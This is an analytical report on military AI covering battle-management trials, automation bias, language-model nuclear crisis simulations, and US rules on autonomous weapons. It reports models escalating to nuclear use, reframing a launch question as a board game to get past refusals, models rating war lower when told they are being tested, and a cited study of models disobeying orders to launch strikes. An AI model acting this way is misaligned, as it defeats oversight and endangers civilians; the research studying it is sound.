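In DASH 2, software matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true if the people also made many mistakes. Developers had two weeks to build their tools, and in one case a single correction would have raised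 the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The number of options is also a problem. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, a battle manager would have to weed out 90 bad options for each problem. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, far longer than writing three plans by hand.

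*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the 97% figure for DASH 3. The figure describes the best system in a trial with seven teams, so it compares the winner with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with the subtle errors in earlier tests. But the simulation could not fully model weather, the general's example of what the software got wrong in DASH 2, so staff added its effects by hand.

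In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool, one to identify objects, one to match weapons to them and one to write plans. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Connecting tools can also compound their errors. If each of the three is right 90% of the time and none corrects the others, the final plan is right about 73% of the time.

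The DASH results are evidence that software can write usable plans very quickly. They are much weaker evidence about trust, because the Air Force has reported how many plans were usable but not how often battle managers caught a bad one.

### Why the findings differ

Research on civilian tasks often finds more deference to AI advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which people followed AI recommendations even when their own judgement would have served them better. This may depend partly on what people know before they receive the advice and what they can check it against.

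| Setting | When the advice arrives | What people can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft surveys | After they have given an answer | The picture, unless features are hidden |
| Israeli experiments | With the target intelligence | The information on the screen |
| Australian simulation | While they watch | The video |
| DASH | Before they have made a plan | Their own expertise |
| A busy headquarters | Before they have studied the target | Whatever they have time to open |

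Respondents in the aircraft surveys had to answer before seeing the machine's advice, and people often stick to a view they have already expressed. An officer who opens a file marked "probable launcher" has given no earlier answer, so the surveys may understate how much such an officer would rely on the software.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software can therefore lead people to check it less carefully, as happened with Patriot crews. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 80, leaving 20. An improved version makes only 20 errors, but its users check less carefully and catch only four, leaving 16. Although the software makes 80% fewer errors, the number its users miss falls by only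 20%.

People tend to rely more on machine advice when a task is difficult or time is short. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial decision support, cites several experiments that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. High stakes seem to have the opposite effect, since the Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the software when many civilians might die. In a real strike, an officer may face difficulty, time pressure and high stakes at once, and no experiment described here tested which of them matters most.

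### From a survey to a full shift

Officers who distrust the software still need time to check its recommendations. Suppose an officer has 300 recommendations to review in a 12-hour shift, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. The officer can check only 72 and must approve or reject the other 228 based on little more than the software's output. If superiors are demanding more targets, as some Israeli officers recalled, even a sceptical officer may approve most of them.

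CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that judgement becomes "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. The same would happen if a human staff sent files too quickly, so people can have this problem even without automation bias.

Experience can also weaken distrust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools, although she considered some of their plans only "about 80% solutions". Her greater trust may have been justified, since she still treated the plans as a starting point. A survey on the first day would have missed this change.

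The aversion in the Israeli study also depends on participants knowing that many civilians are at risk. In Gaza, the military's crude formula could badly underestimate how many people were in a house. An officer who was cautious only when the estimate was high would then have had no reason to take extra care.

People also feel responsibility differently in a real strike than in a survey. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people escape guilt by placing part of the blame for a decision on a machine. Survey participants have less need to do this because nobody dies as a result of their answers.

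The surveys are still good evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. If officers in Gaza approved targets in 20 seconds, the number of targets waiting and the officers' orders may explain it better than trust in the software.

### Moral deskilling

Some ethicists worry about the long-term effects of relying on machine advice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make ethical decisions through lack of practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at a US Army staff school, base their version of the argument on Aristotle. Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular situations. On this view, a commander who keeps accepting a machine's answers is forming a habit of not deliberating.

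The argument applies even if the software gives good advice. Suppose a program proposes a lawful and sensible time for every strike for five years, so the officers who use it never have to weigh military urgency against the danger to nearby families. If the program then fails, or meets a situation its designers did not foresee, those officers must make a judgement they have hardly practised. Dobos and colleagues add that this loss of skill could also affect them in civilian life.

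There is little evidence that relying on machine advice weakens soldiers' ability to weigh civilian lives. Ringquist and Thompson make a philosophical argument without measuring the effect, and they decline to judge whether Israeli officers in Gaza lost any skill. Patriot operators became worse at classifying aircraft by hand after relying on automation, but that is a technical skill, and moral judgment may or may not fade in the same way. The Australian result suggests a reason for doubt, since soldiers who ignore the software still have to think for themselves.

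Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in a later DASH trial, says a well-designed tool can instead free up an operator's mental resources (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Officers who no longer have to calculate fuel loads could spend that time on harder questions, including ethical ones, unless commanders use it to demand more plans. Ringquist and Thompson accept that AI can improve decisions, and note that routinely ignoring a useful tool would also show poor judgement.

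A proper test would follow two similar groups of officers for several years, one of which used the software every day, and then give both groups the same difficult cases without it. The experiments described here lasted from a few minutes to about two weeks, so they cannot settle the question.

### Remedies

One simple remedy is to tell users how thoroughly a system has been tested. Cadets in the West Point study changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public changed theirs about equally often in the two cases, 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. The cadets' response was sensible, but it would not have made them more accurate, because the experimenters had made the advice right or wrong at random. In a real headquarters, this habit would help only if the test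 results were reported honestly and came from conditions like those of the current war.

In the Israeli study, explanations closed the gap between human and machine advice, the largest reported effect on military users. But the problem in that study was too little trust in machine advice, and a remedy for that could worsen over-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which easily understood explanations reduced over-reliance, while *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites studies that link more elaborate explanations to greater over-reliance. An analyst can check a dated photograph in seconds, but may accept a page of technical reasoning because it looks thorough.

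Another approach is to make users think before they can accept the advice, using what psychologists call "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment on civilian tasks in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance significantly more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

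For targeting, such a device could ask the officer to describe the building from a recent photograph before displaying the software's label. This would restore the order used in the aircraft surveys, where people formed their own view first. If this step took 30 seconds per target, 300 targets would take two and a half hours of a 12-hour shift, so a commander would have to accept a shorter list or assign more officers.

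## Language models in simulated crises and the risk of escalation

The experiments with soldiers mostly tested single decisions, such as whether to approve one strike. Military AI could also affect whether a crisis becomes a war or a small war grows. Escalation is an increase, intended or unintended, in the intensity or scope of a conflict. AI in command could cause it in at least three ways.

Military AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate. President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Several of his advisers had at first wanted to bomb the missile sites. If software had let both sides plan and launch an attack within hours, Kennedy might have thought it too dangerous to wait. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes it as somewhat likely that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times will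 soon increase escalation in proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides.

Software could also produce a false warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. AI might filter out such errors, but developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because it has no real ones to learn from. AI-generated disinformation could also make it harder for governments to work out what is happening, although *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that better early warning could offset this.

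AI advice could be biased towards force. For example, a staff officer at US European Command might give a language model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. If all five of its suggestions would move American forces closer to the border, a commander would escalate even by choosing the mildest one.

Researchers have mostly studied the risk of escalation, by having language models play governments in fictional crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models. Each model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. All five escalated at first, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security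 experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now long outdated.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The most detailed simulation is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. His *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led fictional states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 but a much larger army.

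On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the American strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw a description of each option but not its number.

| Level | Options | What they include |
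|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | Complete surrender, withdrawals, a minimal concession |
| 0 | 1 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | Nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 to 725 | 3 | One tactical nuclear strike up to several |
| 850 to 950 | 2 | Threats to destroy cities |
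| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

In all 21 games, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and both sides did so in 95% of games. At least one side reached level 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in 95% of games, and level 850 in 76%.

Press reports differ because they use the same figure, 95%, for two things. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it to nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling. Both figures are in Payne's paper. The count of nuclear use may be slightly too high because it covers everything from level 450 up, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any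 nuclear use.

The models also used nuclear weapons in far less than 95% of their moves. By the count in Payne's appendix, they chose level 450 or higher 28 times before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11%. But a small risk per move adds up over a long game. If each move had an independent 5% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in an average game of about 31 moves would be 80%.

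The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options below zero, not even a symbolic concession. Their most conciliatory action was returning to the starting line, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at the nuclear level. They did so after 18% of actions at level 450 or above according to the paper's main text, or 14% according to its appendix.

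All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never attacked them.

### The effect of deadlines

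Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the instructions said that the crisis would end after 12 to 20 turns, and this deadline changed which model won.

| Model | Games won against other models, no deadline | Games won against other models, with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

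Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents took territory. Its median peak on the ladder was 175 in these games and 900 in games with a deadline. In one game, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win a set of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, and its reasoning was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

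GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In another game, Gemini predicted on turn 19 that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. An armed force that tested a model only in slow crises could likewise overestimate its restraint.

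The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one scenario, the instructions stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in that scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

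### How much the game itself explains

Panda and Reddie (2026), who use wargames to study nuclear crises, critique Payne's results in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*. They argue that treating games between models as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to show how people make decisions under pressure. Games between models provide evidence only about models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do, and Payne himself says that such simulations need checking against human behaviour. The results can still be relevant to the advice that a model might give.

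Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which mostly analyses threats and resolve. They add that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private. This is plausible, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so much more restrained than Claude in games without a deadline. Payne's hypothesis is that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 hold back until a deadline overcame its restraint. Panda and Reddie write that he blames this training for making models escalate, which is close to the opposite. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base in the 2024 study fits Payne's hypothesis better than their version of it.

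Payne's rules explain some of the results more simply. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a side that fell five points behind lost the game. A state that conceded while the other attacked therefore moved closer to defeat. One scenario also included a warning that allies would defect if the player backed down. Refusing to concede was a sensible way to play under these conditions. The scoring counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths, although Payne writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that he reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be.

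Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, shows that instructions can lead models to recommend a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs under every condition, even when their side was already winning. With an English prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a launch in 90% of runs when it was the only way to win, but never when the sides were level or its own side was ahead.

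The language of the prompt also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations. When the sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. In a separate test where its side was already winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and launches fell from 93% to 37%. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral cost and the lives at stake, which the prompt did not mention. This gives some support to Panda and Reddie's point about training texts, since Japanese writing on nuclear weapons comes from a different history. But most of the other models launched about as often in Japanese as in English.

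Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented the decision as a board game. A planner might likewise get a refusal when asking directly, but a recommendation to launch after calling the question an exercise.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A larger test avoids some of these problems by giving the models no game to win. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They work for CSIS and Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon. They varied which real country the model was advising and how they described the threat, then asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using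 either one.

Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, with Baidu's ERNIE lowest and Zhipu's GLM highest. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Less than 2% of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question, and only one of them would see a nuclear threat on the list. Consistent answers were not necessarily restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

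The country a model advised affected how often it chose a nuclear option more than the description of the threat did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. The difference between countries may partly reflect their real policies, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. But a planner who uses a model to play North Korea in an exercise cannot tell whether the model's threats are realistic.

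GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached level 450 in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Reached level 450 in every game |
| Touchent | Advise on a last move that wins without retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |
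| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

Some of the gap arises because the first two rows count games and the others count single answers. Most of the rest must come from differences in the task, since the model was the same. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-5.2, or any other model, hawkish or dovish without describing the test.

### Tests, advisers and the missing human comparison

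Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from about 21 to about 7 when he added a sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model gave a lower rating. Before he added the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. Afterwards, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This change happened mainly because success and public support had less effect on the ratings, not because civilian casualties had more effect in every model.

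A military buyer that tells a model it is undergoing a safety test may see it escalate less than it does when staff later use it. Real tests are rarely so explicit, though, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark includes people who faced the same choices, so it is unclear whether a human player would have conceded more often under Payne's rules, or whether experts would have recommended fewer nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues want to collect expert answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with business students by giving them the same crisis briefings and options, though students are a weaker guide than generals to how a government would behave.

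A model that plays a leader is also very different from one that advises a staff. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. The paper argues that arms control would be unenforceable if armed forces used such models. That conclusion holds only if the model can launch weapons itself. A headquarters can reject a model's recommendation, and its officers can consult allies, request more intelligence or wait, options that most of these tests do not offer.

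A model that can only advise could still do harm. For example, it might include a nuclear threat in a list of five options, which could make a conventional attack look moderate. How often this would change the decision depends on how much officers rely on the advice, which none of these simulations measured.

### Civilian targets

Besides recommending escalation, a model might recommend attacking civilians. Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations of an air war between six fictional countries. Five of the 30 possible actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

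| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. Picking at random would have produced about 42 such strikes in each simulation. But bombing a refugee camp serves no military purpose, and the principle of distinction forbids every such strike. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the expected deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed this increase.

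Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half of its options were strikes. The options also named their targets openly, whereas a real planning tool would be more likely to recommend striking a building it had mislabelled, as with the Minab school. The test did not cover such errors.

### Changes that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of the 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues. They varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and added short instructions to its prompt. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

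| Change | Escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Requiring the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted greatly reduced escalation, whereas telling it about escalation had little effect. The requirement also eliminated nuclear strikes, which had occurred about six times across the ten unmodified runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

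The changes are easy to make and promising, but tests on one small model are not enough to support this conclusion. The countries escalated less over the 14 days, but they still escalated. The study also did not measure whether they achieved their aims, so countries that escalated less may have given in to an invader. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. An officer who wants bolder options can also delete an instruction meant to reduce escalation.

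It is unclear whether these changes would work as well on current models, because newer models have since overtaken all those tested in the studies here. The tested models include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which Chupilkin tested in August 2026. The studies do not show whether newer models escalate less, because each used a different task. Running the same test on every new model would show this, provided that developers had not trained the models on it.

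### AI in nuclear command

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios. He is more concerned about models that advise decision-makers. AI could be used in nuclear command well before the decision to launch. Warning software could combine satellite and radar data to assess whether an attack is under way. Planning software could update target lists and draft options for a president. In communications, AI could route messages around damaged links or summarise reports from several commands.

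SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up decisions and improve warning and targeting, but also add vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental nuclear escalation. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning and in predicting equipment maintenance needs, and recommends that states limit their own use of AI because an agreement would be hard to verify. Maintenance is the safer of the two uses because a wrong prediction there does not affect what leaders believe about an enemy.

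On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that Britain, France and the United States had already made a similar commitment in a joint document. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having now made similar statements, all except Israel and North Korea.

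In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces this to the president's role as commander-in-chief and to several laws, one of which lets him order the delivery of nuclear material to the armed forces for whatever use he considers necessary. These powers do not determine what software may inform his decision. The Trump administration has kept the policy of human control. According to the encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop.

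Suppose warning software reports twelve incoming missiles with 94% confidence. Planning software offers the president three options, all of which include a nuclear strike, and an adviser tells him he has eight minutes to decide. He picks the smallest strike. All of these pledges would permit this because a human made the decision, even though software supplied the reason for it and the options. Much like the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, the president would have the authority to refuse but no independent way to check the warning.

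The pledges do not cover conventional attacks either. Targeting software with no record that a radar warns of nuclear attack might recommend bombing it because it also guides air defences. The other side could take the strike as preparation for a nuclear one. Even the central promise is vague, because states have not agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means, according to SIPRI. One government might mean that a president gives the order, while another might mean that officers must also confirm the warning independently.

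Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars. How planning software treats a small nuclear strike therefore matters more. In Payne's games, Claude and Gemini treated such a strike as just another step in escalation.

A stronger pledge could require people to confirm any warning with a second type of sensor that uses different software, and require every list of options to include waiting. Petrov had no such rule in 1983, but he had a reason independent of the satellites to doubt their alarm, and enough time to act on it.

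## United States rules on human judgement and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy on conventional weapons is looser than the nuclear pledges, which specify a decision that a human must make. Its main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it as proof that American weapons need one. It also does not apply to software that only recommends targets. In 2026 the Pentagon got into a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, because the company refused to remove two existing limits on military use from its terms.

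### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a force uses the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the text also leaves unclear who decides what is appropriate. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a staff with a week to plan. But officials interpret the standard themselves, so they are unlikely to conclude that they have breached it.

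Before the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that, contrary to common belief, the directive did not ban autonomous weapons and the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text added neither a ban nor a requirement for a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgement in advance by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then release a weapon that picks the individual targets. When a commander approves a planned American strike, that approval is part of the military's targeting procedure, not a requirement of Directive 3000.09.

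The directive's requirements for a weapon depend largely on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Homing missiles are usually semi-autonomous, as an American drone would be if it had the terminal guidance that Ukrainian pilots use. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

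Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Teams can do research and early design work without this approval.

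Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. This exemption would cover Patriot when it protects a base from missiles, although Patriot missiles killed three coalition airmen in 2003. Non-lethal systems such as jammers are exempt if they affect only equipment. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones or systems "that are not weapon systems".

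Weapons exempt from the senior review must still pass realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended area and time, it must end the attack or get input from an operator. The armed forces must also train operators and retest software after changing it. The directive allows some risk, because "minimizing" failures means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

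The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements and the law of war still apply under a waiver, but the directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon about them for months without learning which weapons had been reviewed.

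The 2023 text is apparently still in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. Law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the update could radically change American policy. The 2023 revision did not make radical changes. Breaking Defense reported that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and made the review process much clearer, but imposed no major new limits.

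### A recommendation and a weapon under review

Suppose the Pentagon is buying two products that look for mobile missile launchers. Both use the same image-recognition software, which mistakes one in 20 fuel lorries for a launcher.

The first product is a decision-support system at a headquarters. It wrongly marks a lorry as a launcher, an officer approves the strike, and a missile kills the driver. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the software, because it is not a weapon system. It does apply to the missile, but the missile's tests measure whether it hits the lorry the officer chose, not whether that lorry is a launcher. The directive therefore does not require anyone to test for the software's error.

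The second product is an armed drone that an officer releases over a valley to attack any launcher it finds. It is an autonomous weapon because the officer chooses a type of target rather than a specific group. Three senior officials must approve it twice. They can ask how often it attacks fuel lorries and refuse to field it if the answer is one in 20.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
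|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software that recommends a launcher | Not covered | No |
| Missile fired at a launcher an officer selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, but testing and legal review |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from missiles | Supervised autonomous weapon | No, but testing and legal review |
| Drone sent to attack any launcher in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

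The directive treats the drone more strictly because no person will check the lorry before the drone attacks it. That makes sense if the officer at the headquarters can spot the error. If that officer has only 14 seconds per target, the two products will kill drivers at much the same rate, even though only the drone will have gone through the review.

The boundary can also depend on where engineers install the software. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. The recognition software would therefore come under the testing rules if it were built into an armed drone's controls, but probably not if it analysed the same drone's video at a headquarters. Just Security adds that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack.

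### Should the rules cover decision support?

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways want to close this gap. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, they argue, like Dorsey and Bo, that officials have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgement. The memo's example is a system that ranks targets and gives a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each one. When the chosen target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already nearby. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and provides a new damage estimate. The commander and the lawyer then have to weigh the target's escape against the extra risk to civilians, using figures the software produced.

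In this example, the system works properly and reports the larger blast. The memo also lists ways the system could fail. An enemy could feed it false sensor data or corrupt its training. A model trained to please its users might understate civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo does not show that any of them has caused a wrongful strike.

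Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend Directive 3000.09 in four ways. A named person would be accountable for each attack that used such software. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The military would keep readable logs of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons. They also recommend more research and training, and standards for buying such systems.

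The review at every stage would be the hardest to carry out. With 1,000 targets, five stages and ten minutes for each review, a headquarters would need about 833 hours of work, or 70 people each working a 12-hour shift. Commanders who refused to provide them would get either a shorter target list or hurried reviews that satisfy the rule only formally. The logs would take much less work and would have resolved some of the open questions about Minab.

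The main reply is that existing rules already cover decision-support software. Officers still have to verify a target, consult the no-strike list and weigh civilian harm, whether the suggestion came from a program or a colleague. Commanders remain answerable under military law. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Trump's memorandum also places accountability for AI within the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The memorandum requires agencies to test their AI systems, and Congress had already used the defence act for 2026 to order a common framework for assessing AI models. A second approval process might delay software that helps analysts find civilians, and a review designed for weapons would be a poor fit for a program that changes every few weeks.

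This reply is right that no legal vacuum exists. But while targeting rules cover what an officer must check, they don't limit how often the software issued to that officer may be wrong, or ensure that the officer has time to check. A narrower reform could address this by requiring realistic tests of the software with its users, at the pace commanders intend to work, without making three senior officials approve every update.

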